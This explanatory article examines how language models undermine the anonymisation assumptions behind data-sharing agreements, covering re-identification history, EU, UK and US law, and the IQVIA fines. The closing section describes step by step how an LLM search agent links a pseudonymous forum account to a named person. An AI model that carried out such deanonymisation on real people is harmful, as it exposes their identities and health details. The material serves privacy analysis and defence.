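# How capable language models weaken the anonymisation assumptions behind data-sharing agreements

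## What does a data-sharing agreement assume when it calls data anonymous?

A data-sharing agreement is a contract under which one body (the sharer) gives another (the recipient) a copy of data, or access to it, on stated conditions. Hospitals sign them with universities, statistical offices with economists, and companies with advertisers or with one another. Much of this data describes people, and many of the agreements depend on the claim that nobody can identify them. The sharer deletes the names and makes a few other details less precise, and both sides then treat the data as anonymous. Language models, the AI systems that read and write text, now make some of that work easy to undo. They can pick out the revealing details in a document, search the web for someone who fits them and assess the candidates. They make little difference to other kinds of data. Which agreements are at risk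 depends on what the two sides assumed when they signed.

### What the label is worth

Ohm's 2010 law review article *Broken Promises of Privacy* describes health researchers who pass patient data to other researchers, websites that sell transaction records to advertisers, and banks that strip customer data before their own marketing departments see it. Governments share data too. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney reported in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000) that 44 of the 50 US states collected records of hospital stays, and that many of them gave copies to researchers and sold copies to industry.

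The label matters because it removes legal duties. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers only personal data. A body that holds personal data needs consent or some other lawful basis, must tell people what it does with their records, and must in many cases delete them on request. Anonymous data carries none of these duties. Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining de-identification* that a retailer's purchase log becomes far cheaper to store, share and sell once it stops counting as personal information. The recipient may also pass the data on, since anyone may use and share anonymous data much more freely, according to the lawyers Fritz and Pfleger (2026). American health law is similar. The law firm Foley explains in *Office of Civil Rights Releases Guidance on De-Identification of PHI* that the federal Privacy Rule does not restrict the use or disclosure of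 properly de-identified health data. "De-identified" is the nearest US term to "anonymous".

If data is wrongly labelled anonymous, the people it describes lose all of these protections at once. They will probably never find out, because the duty to inform them is lost too.

### Eight invented patients

Suppose that a hospital wants to send the following records to a university. All eight people are fictional.

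| Name | Birth date | Sex | Postcode | Diagnosis | Nurse's note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Berg | 14 Mar 1961 | F | 4021 | Asthma | Sleeps badly |
| Carol Dunn | 2 Sep 1963 | F | 4023 | Diabetes | Lives alone |
| Edith Frost | 27 Jan 1964 | F | 4021 | Breast cancer | Judges at national orchid shows |
| Grace Hale | 9 Nov 1966 | F | 4026 | Hypertension | Allergic to penicillin |
| Irene Joss | 30 Jun 1968 | F | 4023 | Depression | Off work since May |
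| Karl Lund | 5 May 1972 | M | 4031 | Hypertension | Smokes |
| Martin Nash | 18 Dec 1975 | M | 4034 | Asthma | Uses inhaler daily |
| Oscar Pike | 21 Aug 1979 | M | 4038 | Epilepsy | No longer drives |

This is record-level data, which has a separate entry for each person. Aggregate data describes a group, as in "two of the eight patients have asthma".

A direct identifier, such as a name, email address or social security number, identifies a person on its own. Quasi-identifiers, such as birth date, sex and postcode, may identify a person in combination but not alone. Using them to identify someone requires auxiliary information, which is anything known or findable outside the shared data, such as an electoral roll or a colleague's birthday. Linkage is matching a record in one source to a record about the same person in another. Re-identification is connecting a record without direct identifiers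 to a particular person. Attribute inference is deducing a fact that the data does not state. For example, a reader who sees "off work since May" in a patient's record can infer that the patient has a job.

The hospital's easiest step is to pseudonymise the data by replacing each name with a code, P1 to P8, and keeping the list that matches codes to names in a drawer. Anyone who gets hold of the list can restore the names, and someone without it can still look for a woman born on 27 January 1964 in postcode 4021. EU law defines anonymous data as data that does not relate to an identified or identifiable person. Under the European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the same file may be anonymous for one holder but not for another.

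To get from codes to something closer to anonymity, the hospital can coarsen values (generalisation) or delete them (suppression). If it drops the notes, cuts birth dates to decades and hides the last digit of the postcode, the five women look like this:

| Code | Born | Sex | Postcode | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1960s | F | 402* | Asthma |
| P2 | 1960s | F | 402* | Diabetes |
| P3 | 1960s | F | 402* | Breast cancer |
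| P4 | 1960s | F | 402* | Hypertension |
| P5 | 1960s | F | 402* | Depression |

The best-known measure of success here is k-anonymity, which Sweeney (2002) defined formally. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifier values in it occurs at least k times, so each record shares its quasi-identifiers with at least k−1 others. The five women form a group with k=5. Someone who knows Edith Frost's birth date, sex and postcode, and knows that she was a patient, finds five rows that fit her equally well. The chance of picking the right one is 1 in 5, or in general no better than 1 in k. If the searcher is not sure that she is in the file, the chance is lower.

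The three men share "1970s, M, 403*" only with each other, so the table reaches k=3. To reach k=5, the hospital would have to delete the men's records or blur all eight records until a man of 47 and a woman of 65 look alike, and the university may not want the data after that. Rijo (2026) observes in *Explaining k-anonymity* that how high k should be is a matter of policy rather than proof. Google's Ads Data Hub, an advertising measurement service, drops result rows that describe fewer than about 50 users, while Amazon's AWS Clean Rooms lets data providers choose any minimum from 2 to 100,000.

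The 1-in-5 chance is only the chance of picking Edith Frost's row. If all five women had breast cancer, the searcher would learn her diagnosis without knowing which row was hers. The 1-in-5 chance also applies to a single release, and may no longer hold when the hospital sends out a second version of the same records.

### Four assumptions

An agreement that treats such a table as anonymous takes four things for granted.

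First, it assumes that the sharer can list the identifying details and remove them. Sweeney explicitly assumed that the data holder can tell which attributes may also appear in outside sources, and added that if the holder misjudges this, the data may be less anonymous than required. Suppose the university asks for the nurse's notes and the hospital leaves them in, never having thought of a hobby as a quasi-identifier. The five women still match on birth decade, sex and postcode, but only one of them judges at orchid shows, and such shows tend to publish their judges' names. The computer scientists Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) went further in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, arguing that in records of purchases, films or web searches, nobody can tell in advance which attributes an attacker will know, and that these may vary from one target to another.

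The agreement also assumes that linking the remaining data to a person takes scarce skill and money. Rubinstein and Hartzog (2016), in *Anonymization and Risk*, list three conditions for a classic linkage: the target must be in both sources, both must record the matching details in the same way, and the combination of details must be unique to that person. Often one of these conditions fails. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, call the resulting protection "practical obscurity", meaning that identification is possible in theory but too expensive to carry out broadly. This protection therefore depends on the price of identification, which can change.

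The agreement also assumes that the recipient either lacks the auxiliary information or will keep a promise not to use it. Sweeney conceded that a data holder cannot always know what each recipient knows, and suggested that policies and contracts could help. The US Federal Trade Commission included contracts in its 2012 test, which Rubinstein and Hartzog quote. Under that test, data falls outside the commission's privacy framework if a company takes reasonable measures to de-identify it, publicly commits not to re-identify it, and forbids recipients by contract to try. The contract binds the recipient that signs it, but doesn't stop a thief, or a departing employee who copies the file, from re-identifying the people in it.

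Finally, the agreement assumes that an assessment made on the day of transfer will stay valid. Ohm calls the usual practice "release-and-forget", because the sharer alters the records, hands them over and doesn't try to track what happens next. Rubinstein and Hartzog warn against relying on risk assessments that can't account for new data or better analytical techniques. If Edith Frost's orchid society puts twenty years of newsletters online in 2028, for example, her record becomes easier to identify even though the recipient's copy hasn't changed. Nobody can reverse an identification, either. Narayanan and Shmatikov point out that once someone has linked a record to a real name, any later pseudonym that reveals part of the same record can be traced to that name too.

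### The early warnings

Researchers and journalists showed long ago that these assumptions could fail. In the 1990s the Massachusetts agency that bought health insurance for state employees held records on about 135,000 employees and family members. It believed the data was anonymous, so it gave a copy to researchers and sold another to industry. Sweeney bought the Cambridge voter list for twenty dollars. Both the list and the health records included ZIP code (the US postcode), birth date and sex. Six Cambridge voters shared a birth date with the governor, William Weld, counting Weld himself. Three of them were men, and only Weld lived in his ZIP code, so the three columns were enough to identify his health records.

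This works so often because there are far more possible combinations of ZIP code, sex and birth date than there are people. Cambridge had 54,805 voters and five ZIP codes, so two sexes and 100 years of birth dates gave 2 × 5 × 36,500 = 365,000 combinations. Sweeney estimated from the 1990 census that 87% of the US population (216 million of 248 million) were probably unique on these three fields. The figure fell to 53% with town in place of ZIP code, and to 18% with county. *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, by Golle, later put the figure for the original three fields at 63% using the 2000 census, which is much lower but still covers most Americans.

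In 2006, a team at AOL posted some 20 million search queries from about 657,000 users for academic researchers. AOL had replaced user names with numbers, but the queries still contained social security numbers and medical conditions, as Jesdanun (2006) reported for the Associated Press in *Privacy breach spurs AOL shake-up*. In *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749*, Barbaro and Zeller (2006) of the New York Times identified one user from her searches for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, houses sold in a particular subdivision and several people called Arnold. She was Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow, who confirmed that the searches were hers. AOL took the file down and apologised, but copies kept circulating.

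Two months later Netflix published 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations, and assured the public that it had removed all identifying information. Narayanan and Shmatikov wrote an algorithm that scores every record by how closely its ratings and dates fit what an attacker knows about a subscriber. Rarely rated films count for more, and the algorithm reports a match only when the best record scores well above the second best. Eight ratings, two of them possibly wrong, with dates accurate to within a fortnight, were enough to single out 99% of the records. That figure measures how distinctive the records are, but singling out a record does not reveal the subscriber's name. To find names, the two researchers used public ratings on the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), whose terms of service restricted them to a few dozen users. They matched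 two of these users to Netflix records and called the result a proof of concept.

Data-sharing agreements survived all this, and ten years after the AOL release, Rubinstein and Hartzog found privacy law largely unchanged. Regulators had never demanded perfect anonymisation. US officials accept two methods of de-identification, which the HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* explains, and a summary on JD Supra notes that both leave some risk even when a hospital applies them properly. Measured re-identification rates looked reassuring. In one test that Rubinstein and Hartzog cite, statistical experts went through about 15,000 de-identified patient records, found 216 unique profiles and 28 possible matches, and correctly identified two people. Critics replied that such tests assume an artificially limited attacker, which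 is a fair complaint about this one because it was confined to age, sex and ZIP code.

A more practical reason is what the attacks required. Sweeney had two tables with the same three columns. Narayanan and Shmatikov had two sets of film ratings and the expertise to write an algorithm to match them. The AOL logs were free text with no columns to match, so reporters identified a user by hand. Barbaro and Zeller wrote that it "did not take much investigating", but someone still had to read one user's searches, follow up the hints and ask Arnold herself. Several bloggers claimed to have found other users, but nobody was going to repeat this work for all 657,000.

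Lermen and colleagues similarly argue that pseudonymous internet accounts stayed safe for so long because an attacker needed either structured data or hours of a skilled investigator's time, which people saved for high-value targets. They think language models reduce this labour, and do not suggest that the models find clues a good investigator would miss. Their search agent, a language model that runs web searches, reads the results and decides its next step, cost between $1 and $4 per profile.

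## When does the law count shared data as anonymous?

Whether shared data counts as anonymous depends on the country and, in Europe, on who holds the data. The test in European and British law is how realistically someone could identify the people in it. American health law lets hospitals either remove a fixed list of details or hire an expert to assess the risk of identification. A newer American rule restricts some exports of data even if nobody can identify the people in it.

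### What "identifiable" means in the EU

The European test comes from Recital 26 of the GDPR, one of the explanatory passages that precede its articles. A person is identifiable if the body that holds the data, or anyone else, could identify them by "means reasonably likely to be used". The assessment must consider cost, time, the technology available at the time and technological developments.

The Court of Justice of the European Union has mostly defined these means by what it excludes. According to a summary of the case law by the EDPB, the board of the EU's national data protection authorities, a method may not count if it is impossible in practice, takes disproportionate time, money and labour, or breaks the law. The likelihood of identification must be insignificant, but not necessarily zero.

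Someone can also identify a person without learning their name. For the EDPB, identifying people means distinguishing them from others in a given context, so that someone could treat them differently. If a street camera shows several people in black suits and several with dogs, but only one person in a black suit with a dog, that description identifies the person. An advertising firm's profile of you also identifies you if the firm recognises your phone or computer by its settings and chooses adverts for you.

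The data must also relate to the person, which it can do in unexpected ways. A taxi company may record its cars' locations to plan routes. If the same records show when each driver takes a break, they also relate to the drivers.

### One file, two holders

The leading case concerns the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failed banks. The SRB asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular for comments and passed some of these to the consultancy Deloitte. It replaced the commenters' names with codes that only the SRB could match to names. Some commenters complained that nobody had told them their comments might go to Deloitte. The SRB replied that the comments were anonymous to Deloitte, so it had not passed on any personal data.

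The Court ruled on 4 September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*, that pseudonymised data is not automatically personal data for everyone. It may be anonymous for a recipient that cannot realistically identify the people behind the codes, while remaining personal data for the sharer, which has the key. The SRB still lost on the point in dispute. Its duty to tell people who would receive their data arose when it collected their comments, and it knew then who had written them, so it did not matter whether Deloitte could identify them.

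The Court therefore did not need to decide whether Deloitte could have identified anyone. That question would be harder today, because the comments were free text, and people writing about their own losses may reveal more than a code would.

Suppose the hospital with the eight patients sends its coded records to the university. The hospital still holds personal data and must tell patients about the university. Whether the university also holds personal data depends on its role. If it decides for itself what to study, the EDPB would assess the records from the university's position. If it only analyses them on the hospital's instructions, the records are personal data for the university too, and it has the legal duties of a "processor", a body that handles personal data for another. Without this rule, a company could escape the GDPR by outsourcing its work.

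The EDPB also considers who might receive the data after the first recipient. If the university is reasonably likely to pass the records to a drug company, and nobody can rule out that the company could realistically identify patients, the records count as personal data for that transfer and for the company. They indirectly become personal data for the university too, even if it could never identify a patient itself. This is a demanding reading of *SRB*, because the "cannot be ruled out" test is easy to meet and many sharing agreements allow some onward transfer.

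### Who might try, and by what means

A sharer that wants to call its data anonymous must therefore consider who might try to identify the people in it. The EDPB's list includes rogue employees, neighbours, investigative journalists, intelligence agencies, unethical companies and cybercriminals, though not all of them matter in every case. In *OC v Commission*, the Court considered a press release from the standpoint of investigative journalists because journalists were its intended readers, and they have better research skills than the average person.

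A sharer also cannot rely on the recipient's lack of expertise. If a business partner could not carry out an attack but could easily hire someone who can, the EDPB counts the attack among the partner's means. Legal ways to obtain extra information also count. In *Breyer*, an earlier case about website visitors' internet addresses, the court considered it relevant that a website operator could use legal channels to have an address matched to an internet provider's records.

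The EDPB warns against relying on sharers' common argument that nobody would want to identify the people in their data. Motives are hard to prove and may change, and people sometimes identify others by accident or because someone forces them to. The value of an identification matters, since a high value can justify a high cost, but value isn't the same as sensitivity. A hobby such as Edith Frost's orchids may embarrass nobody and still be worth money to an advertiser.

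Laws that forbid re-identification count towards anonymity, because the EDPB assumes that people generally obey the law. Evidence can overturn this assumption, for instance if nobody enforces the ban or others have already broken it. In one of the board's examples, a media company shares data that could be linked to individuals only by using the company's confidential files. The public authority receiving the data would not break into the company's servers. But hackers might intercept the data and could also get into the servers, because the company's security is out of date. The data isn't anonymous for the hackers, so the company upgrades its security and tests again. A contractual ban counts for less than a legal one, and the board accepts it only as a supplement to technical protection.

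### The EDPB's three criteria

The EDPB turned this into a procedure in its Guidelines 02/2026, which replace advice from 2014. The board adopted the current version, 1.0, for public consultation on 7 July 2026, so details may still change.

A sharer can follow the procedure in two ways. In the contextual approach, it works out what each relevant person or organisation could realistically do to identify people. This is the legal test itself, but a sharer that overlooks someone's abilities may wrongly call personal data anonymous. In the simplified approach, the sharer ignores differences in access and resources and considers whether anyone at all could identify people. The likely mistake is then to treat anonymous data as personal, which is safer. The board suggests starting with the simplified approach and turning to the contextual one if a possible attack emerges. The simplified approach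 is optional, so a complainant can't use it to prove that a company broke the law.

Both approaches use the same three criteria. Here is how they apply to the five women in the hospital's table, which gives their birth decade, sex, shortened postcode and diagnosis:

| Criterion | When data meets it | The five women |
|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | No combination of values belongs to only one person | Not met: each woman has a different diagnosis, so every row is unique |
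| No Linkage | Nobody can match a record to one about the same person elsewhere | Uncertain: five rows fit Edith Frost, but a source that also gave her diagnosis would leave one |
| No Inference | Nobody can use the data to reach a specific and meaningful conclusion about one person | Probably met, but not if all five had breast cancer |

The table fails the first criterion, No Record Isolation, even though it has k=5. The hospital calculated k from birth decade, sex and postcode, but the criterion covers every column, including the diagnosis. Real patient records with dozens of columns will nearly always fail it. Data that meets all three criteria is anonymous, but further analysis may show that data failing one is anonymous too. For example, row P3 is unique, but nobody can learn from that alone that P3 is Edith Frost.

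No Inference needs the most explanation, because useful research always lets people draw conclusions. Suppose a bank learns from old loan records that a certain type of applicant often fails to repay, and then turns down a new applicant of that type. The conclusion harms the applicant, but the EDPB does not count this as a breach, because the applicant was never in the records. It suggests preparing the data twice, once with a person's record and once without. If a conclusion about that person can be drawn only from the version with the record, it depends on their record.

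If an attack identifies even one person with enough confidence, the EDPB treats the whole file as containing personal data, unless the holder separates the affected records from the rest. But the attacker must have some way to know which result is right. Guessing everyone's income and getting one right does not count if the attacker cannot tell which one.

The board's most detailed example is close to the hospital's situation. A research institute holds a table of diagnoses with each patient's sex, birth year and shortened postcode, and has deleted the originals. Anyone who knows these details about a person and knows that the person is in the table could link that person to a record. The institute lists who might obtain the table: its authorised staff, accidental recipients, hackers, public authorities and anyone they might pass it to. None of them knows which patients are included. Patients'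 friends may know, but the institute thinks they are extremely unlikely to receive a leaked copy. It therefore concludes that no relevant person could make the link.

This argument depends on keeping the list of participants secret. It would be weaker for a clinic whose patients write about their treatment online, because a search agent could look for those posts and compare their authors with the table.

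### Anonymous data can become personal again

The EDPB states that data can stop being anonymous. Once the likelihood of re-identification is no longer insignificant, the data is personal again, and whoever controls it is accountable for what they do with it. A university that received anonymous records in 2024 could need a legal basis for keeping them by 2027. A security breach can also make data personal again if it exposes information that the sharer had relied on keeping secret.

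The board recommends, but does not require in every case, that holders repeat their assessments from time to time and leave a safety margin for new abilities. Holders that judged a dataset anonymous under the 2014 advice do not have to start again merely because new guidelines exist.

AI is one reason for the margin. The EDPB already considers most documented techniques practical to run on ordinary computers, especially against record-level data. It adds that AI, and "especially agentic AI", will probably reduce the time and cost further. Search agents are one kind of agentic AI. The board also expects AI to help gather and combine scattered information, at least from public sources, but gives no measurements. The reference to public sources matters because a search agent can read an orchid society's newsletters but not a hospital archive it has no access to.

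The cost of an investigation is part of the legal test. If a sharer relies on "disproportionate effort" to treat data as anonymous, a fall in that cost can turn the data into personal data without any change in the law.

### The two IQVIA decisions

In 2026, authorities in France and Italy applied the test to IQVIA, an American health-data company that runs studies for drug makers. IQVIA argued that its patient records were anonymous, and both authorities rejected the argument.

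France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, had already taken a strict line on 13 February 2026, in a case about companies that handled data from doctors and pharmacies. According to Inside Privacy's *France's highest administrative court upholds CNIL's standard on anonymization* (2026), the court held that data is personal if a provider could re-identify it in practice, even with some effort, unless the risk is truly insignificant.

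The CNIL, the French data protection authority, fined IQVIA's French subsidiary €5 million on 26 May. The company had two databases, one supplied by about 14,000 pharmacies and the other by several thousand doctors, which between them covered tens of millions of people. CNIL's *Health data* (2026) lists three reasons why the records were only pseudonymised:

- Each patient had a unique code, which made it possible to follow their care over time.
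- The records were very detailed. The doctors' database included marital status, number of children, allergies, weight, height and sick leave.
- Someone could combine the records with public information to identify people.

IQVIA relied on the *SRB* judgment, but before that judgment it had never disputed that its two databases contained personal data, and it had asked the CNIL to authorise them on that basis. The CNIL held that the company had to respect those authorisations. The decision is therefore less useful as a guide for a company that has called its data anonymous from the start. The fine was for other failings, such as poor security and not giving patients enough information, which breached data protection law because the data was personal. Charles Russell Speechlys' *First Sanction Against a Health Data Warehouse Controller* (2026) describes it as the CNIL's first penalty for breaking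 the terms of such an authorisation. The process was also slow, with PPC Land's *CNIL fines IQVIA €5M for health data warehouse breaches* (2026) dating the inspections to 2021.

On 23 September, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined IQVIA's Italian subsidiary €7 million over a database covering about a million patients of 800 family doctors. According to Rijo (2026), in *Italy fines IQVIA €7M over health data of 1M patients*, IQVIA paid for an add-on to the doctors' practice software that copied patient records and sent them out, and in return the doctors got the software free. The records went into a temporary database, and IQVIA then loaded them into the one it used for drug companies' studies. The drug companies received only aggregated reports. Doctors stopped sending records in 2023, but IQVIA continued to use those it had.

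The main problem was again the patient code, which never changed. According to the EDPB's *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing* (2026), the code allowed someone to track patients over time and, together with birth year, sex, location, diagnoses, prescriptions and vaccinations, to single them out. A fixed code makes this possible because each visit adds another detail to the same record. Hundreds of women in a city may share a birth year, but few will also have had the same vaccination, broken wrist and change of medicine in the same years. The Netflix records were distinctive for the same reason.

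*Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* (Hennis, 2026) summarises IQVIA's two defences. The company had produced the codes by hashing, which turns an identifier into a meaningless string. The Garante replied that hashing makes the identifier unreadable but leaves the record just as unique. IQVIA also had an assessment based on k-anonymity, with a final risk value of 3, which it called low. The Garante replied that k-anonymity covers only some of the attributes, so a person may still stand out on the others, as in the hospital's table.

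The Garante also rejected the company's reading of *SRB*. IQVIA presented itself as a mere partner in a project led by a doctors' society. Hennis reports that the Garante looked instead at who had chosen the add-on, paid for it and owned the database, and concluded that IQVIA controlled the data from the moment the data left the surgery. A company that designs the whole system can't claim the position of an outside recipient. The Garante also held that the ability to re-identify patients is enough to stop the data counting as anonymous, whether or not the company intended to use that ability.

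Some patients' records were not even pseudonymous, because doctors had typed names, addresses and tax codes into free-text fields. According to Hennis, the add-on did not remove these details and IQVIA had not checked what it was copying. The EDPB estimates that about 3,370 patients, roughly one in 300, were directly identified, and that the data included health information for about 3,080 of them. A k-anonymity score would not have revealed the problem, because it is calculated from structured columns and does not cover names in free text.

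The Garante gave IQVIA 120 days to comply if it wanted to continue. IQVIA could either find a legal basis and inform patients, or let the doctors anonymise the records themselves under set safeguards. Quotidiano Sanità's *La replica di Iqvia* (2026) reported on 2 October that IQVIA had reserved the right to appeal, so a court may still revise the decision.

Neither authority relied on AI in its reasons for finding that the data was not anonymous. A stable code, a long medical history and some public information were enough. Language models strengthen the case against treating such data as anonymous.

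### A proposal to change the definition

The European Commission wants to settle part of this argument by legislation. Its Digital Omnibus package, proposed in November 2025, would add to the GDPR's definition of personal data. Information would not be personal for a body that cannot identify the person it relates to by means the body is reasonably likely to use. It also would not become personal for that body merely because a later recipient could identify the person.

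The second part conflicts with the EDPB's view of onward transfers. Under the proposal, a university that cannot identify patients would hold anonymous data even if it expected to pass the file to a company that can. Supporters can point out that a researcher who cannot identify anyone gains little from duties designed for people who can, and that few recipients know what later holders might do. Opponents can reply that the data could pass through several holders, each outside the GDPR, before reaching someone able to identify the patients.

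The proposal might not have helped IQVIA, because both authorities found that someone could identify the patients by reasonable means, and in Italy IQVIA had controlled the data from the start.

National governments agreed their position on the package on 21 October 2026, and they want to keep the present definition (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). This position is the Council's basis for negotiating with the European Parliament, and the definition will change only if the two agree on a common text. Until then, an agreement that relies on the Commission's wording is relying on a proposal that is not yet law.

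### American health data: a list or an expert

In the United States, the Privacy Rule under the health-data law HIPAA offers hospitals and insurers two ways to de-identify records.

The first, Safe Harbor, lists 18 kinds of identifier to remove. Most are direct identifiers or close to it: names, telephone and fax numbers, email and internet addresses, social security numbers, medical record and account numbers, licence plates, device numbers, fingerprints and full-face photographs. Two are quasi-identifiers, dates and places. Dates must be cut to the year, and everyone aged 90 or over must be put in a single group. Places smaller than a state must be removed, but the first three digits of a ZIP code can stay if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people. The last item is any other unique number, characteristic or code.

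The hospital could easily apply this list by deleting the names, cutting "27 Jan 1964" to "1964" and shortening the postcodes. But all eight patients were born in different years, so birth year alone would still make every row unique. Even the European k=5 table, which is less precise than the Safe Harbor version, fails No Record Isolation.

Safe Harbor also allows a sharer to give each patient a code if the code is not derived from information about the patient and the sharer keeps the key secret. A random code can qualify even if it stays the same for twenty years. A long medical history under one such code could therefore count as de-identified in the United States but as personal data in Italy.

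The list covers free text as well as columns, so a name in a nurse's note must be removed. Orchid judging is harder to classify, because it may be a unique characteristic but someone has to notice that it is. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify a patient. HHS interprets this condition narrowly in its guidance. Knowing of re-identification studies does not give a hospital actual knowledge about its own recipients, so a report on search agents would not by itself disqualify a file.

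The alternative is Expert Determination. A person with suitable statistical and scientific knowledge must find a very small risk that the expected recipient could identify someone, using the data alone or with other reasonably available information, and must document the methods and results. The rule does not set a numerical threshold for "very small". Like the European test, this method depends on what is reasonably available, which an expert who ignored language models in 2026 would assess poorly.

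Many experts limit their approval to a fixed period, after which the hospital needs a new opinion for further releases. Under the HHS guidance, data already sent out does not necessarily lose its protection when that period ends. In the EU, by contrast, the recipient's copy can become personal data again.

### The motivated intruder

Britain kept the GDPR's basic definition after leaving the EU. To apply it in practice, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, recommends imagining a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person who has no prior knowledge but wants to identify someone in the data. The intruder uses the internet, libraries and public records, and asks people who may know more, but has no specialist skills such as hacking and does not commit burglary.

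The test assumes a motive, which avoids arguments over whether anyone would have one. It also sets a useful middle level of ability, above a casual reader and below an intelligence agency. But that level rises as ordinary tools improve. When the ICO first described the intruder in 2012, a competent member of the public with internet access could run searches and read the results. The same person can now give the nurse's notes to a search agent and have it look for every patient. Some of what the ICO once excluded as specialist knowledge is now available to anyone who can describe the task. A file that passed in 2012 may therefore fail today, especially if it contains text.

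### Data that stays restricted either way

The US Justice Department took another approach in a national security rule that came into force in April 2025. The rule limits the transfer of large amounts of Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, or to people and companies with close ties to them. It covers data "regardless of whether the data is anonymized, pseudonymized, de-identified, or encrypted".

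Whether the rule applies depends instead on the kind of data and how many people or devices it covers. The thresholds are more than 10,000 Americans for health or financial data, more than 1,000 devices for precise location data, and more than 100 Americans for human genomic data. The rule prohibits selling such data to the listed countries and similar commercial deals, and allows some contracts with suppliers, employees and investors only if they meet security requirements. Exemptions include some medical research.

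A Safe Harbor file on 20,000 patients therefore falls outside the Privacy Rule but may still fall under this one. The government reasoned that a hostile state could use other datasets and advanced technology, including AI, to undo the de-identification. The government chose not to rely on case-by-case assessments of whether such an attempt would succeed.

Advances in re-identification therefore affect the tests very differently:

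| Test | What decides the result | Effect of better techniques |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Means reasonably likely to be used | Anonymous data can become personal, including copies already shared |
| UK motivated intruder | What a competent, determined person could find out | The same file becomes harder to pass |
| HIPAA Expert Determination | An expert's view of the risk | The next opinion may differ, but earlier releases generally stand |
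| HIPAA Safe Harbor | 18 identifiers and the hospital's actual knowledge | None, unless the government changes the list or the hospital learns of a specific risk |
| US bulk-data rule | Type of data, number of people and recipient | None |

The fixed tests are easier to apply, and compliance is easier to prove, so a hospital may prefer Safe Harbor. But a file can still satisfy the list years after the people in it have become easy to identify. International agreements have to deal with both kinds of test. If an American hospital sends a Safe Harbor file to a university in Milan, "de-identified" in the contract means that the hospital followed US law. The university still has to work out whether it can realistically identify the patients, and reconsider as its tools improve.

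## How does a language model work out who wrote or is described in a text?

Language models can identify people from text in two ways. They can collect clues about anyone the text describes and look for a person who fits, or they can recognise the writer from what they learned in training. Only the first method can identify the patient in a nurse's note, because the second works only on the writer, the nurse.

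### Small clues add up

A language model can find clues to a person's identity by inferring personal details, such as location, from a text. This is called attribute inference. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commenter who complains about always getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, inferred that the writer was in Melbourne, where drivers commonly make this unusual turn. The comment contains no place name, so software that removes place names would leave it unchanged.

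The researchers tested nine models on 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments. Each model had to infer up to eight attributes per person: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time, with accuracy ranging from 98% for sex to 63% for income. The researchers estimated that GPT-4 worked 240 times faster than human labellers, at a hundredth of the cost.

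The researchers read the Reddit profiles themselves and wrote down what they believed about each user, with help from search engines and the names of the forums. No user confirmed these answers, so the 85% measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers, who may sometimes have been wrong.

They also ran the comments through a commercial anonymisation tool that deleted places, names, organisations, dates and ages. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to 55%, which is still high for text with the locations removed. The tool worked best where people had stated a fact outright. Accuracy fell by only 8 percentage points on the few attributes the labellers found hardest to infer.

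Each attribute may be only a weak clue to someone's name, but together they quickly reduce the number of people who fit. Suppose that Edith Frost, the invented patient who judges at orchid shows, also posts on a gardening forum as "mossycat". Over three years she mentions a tram line in her city, the school library where she works, her age, an orchid show she judged and her radiotherapy. If the city has 600,000 residents, about 300,000 are women. Perhaps 20,000 of those women are in their early sixties, and 20 of those work in school libraries. Probably only one of the 20 judges orchids.

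### From a forum account to a name

Lermen and colleagues automated this kind of narrowing in a procedure with four stages, which they call extract, search, reason and calibrate. The procedure takes a target and a pool of candidates, and looks for the candidate who is the same person as the target. Here the target is "mossycat", and the pool is 50,000 named public career profiles.

A model extracts the clues by ignoring forum posts that reveal nothing and condensing the rest into a short description: a woman in her early sixties, school librarian, orchid judge, treated for cancer, living in the city with that tram line. It condenses the career profiles in the same way. This works on almost any text, whereas the Netflix attack needed ratings.

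The search stage uses embeddings because having a model read all 50,000 profiles closely for every target would be expensive. An embedding is a long series of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the embedding of "school librarian" is close to that of "runs the library at a secondary school". A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which treats each series as an arrow and compares the arrows' directions. The computer multiplies the two series number by number, adds up the products and divides the total by the product of the arrows' lengths. A result of 1 means that the arrows point in exactly the same direction.

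Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If the forum account has the embedding (3, 4) and one career profile has (4, 3), both have length 5, and their similarity is (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96. A profile with the embedding (5, 0) scores 15/25 = 0.6. The calculation takes so little computing that the attacker can repeat it for every profile in the pool and keep the 100 with the highest scores.

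The highest-scoring profile often belongs to the wrong person, because embeddings capture general resemblance. A librarian in the right city who grows roses might score higher than Frost. In the reasoning stage, a model therefore compares the details of the shortlisted profiles. It can reject the rose grower and an orchid judge who lives 300 kilometres away, and choose Frost, the librarian whose profile mentions an orchid society. A more capable and expensive model then checks whether Frost's profile matches the text.

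Finally, the attacker decides whether to believe the answer. The model gives a confidence score, perhaps 0.95 for Frost, and the attacker accepts only answers above a chosen threshold. If Frost had never mentioned orchids, 20 librarians might have fitted equally well, the score might have been 0.2 and the attacker would have rejected the answer. Calibration means setting the threshold so that few accepted answers are wrong. In this case the answer is right, and the attacker can now link the posts about radiotherapy to Frost.

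Recall and precision measure how well such an attack works. Recall is the share of targets that the attacker identifies correctly, and precision is the share of the attacker's claimed identifications that are correct. An attacker who names 50 out of 100 targets and gets 45 of them right has 45% recall and 90% precision. A higher confidence threshold for naming someone usually raises precision and lowers recall.

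### What the experiments found

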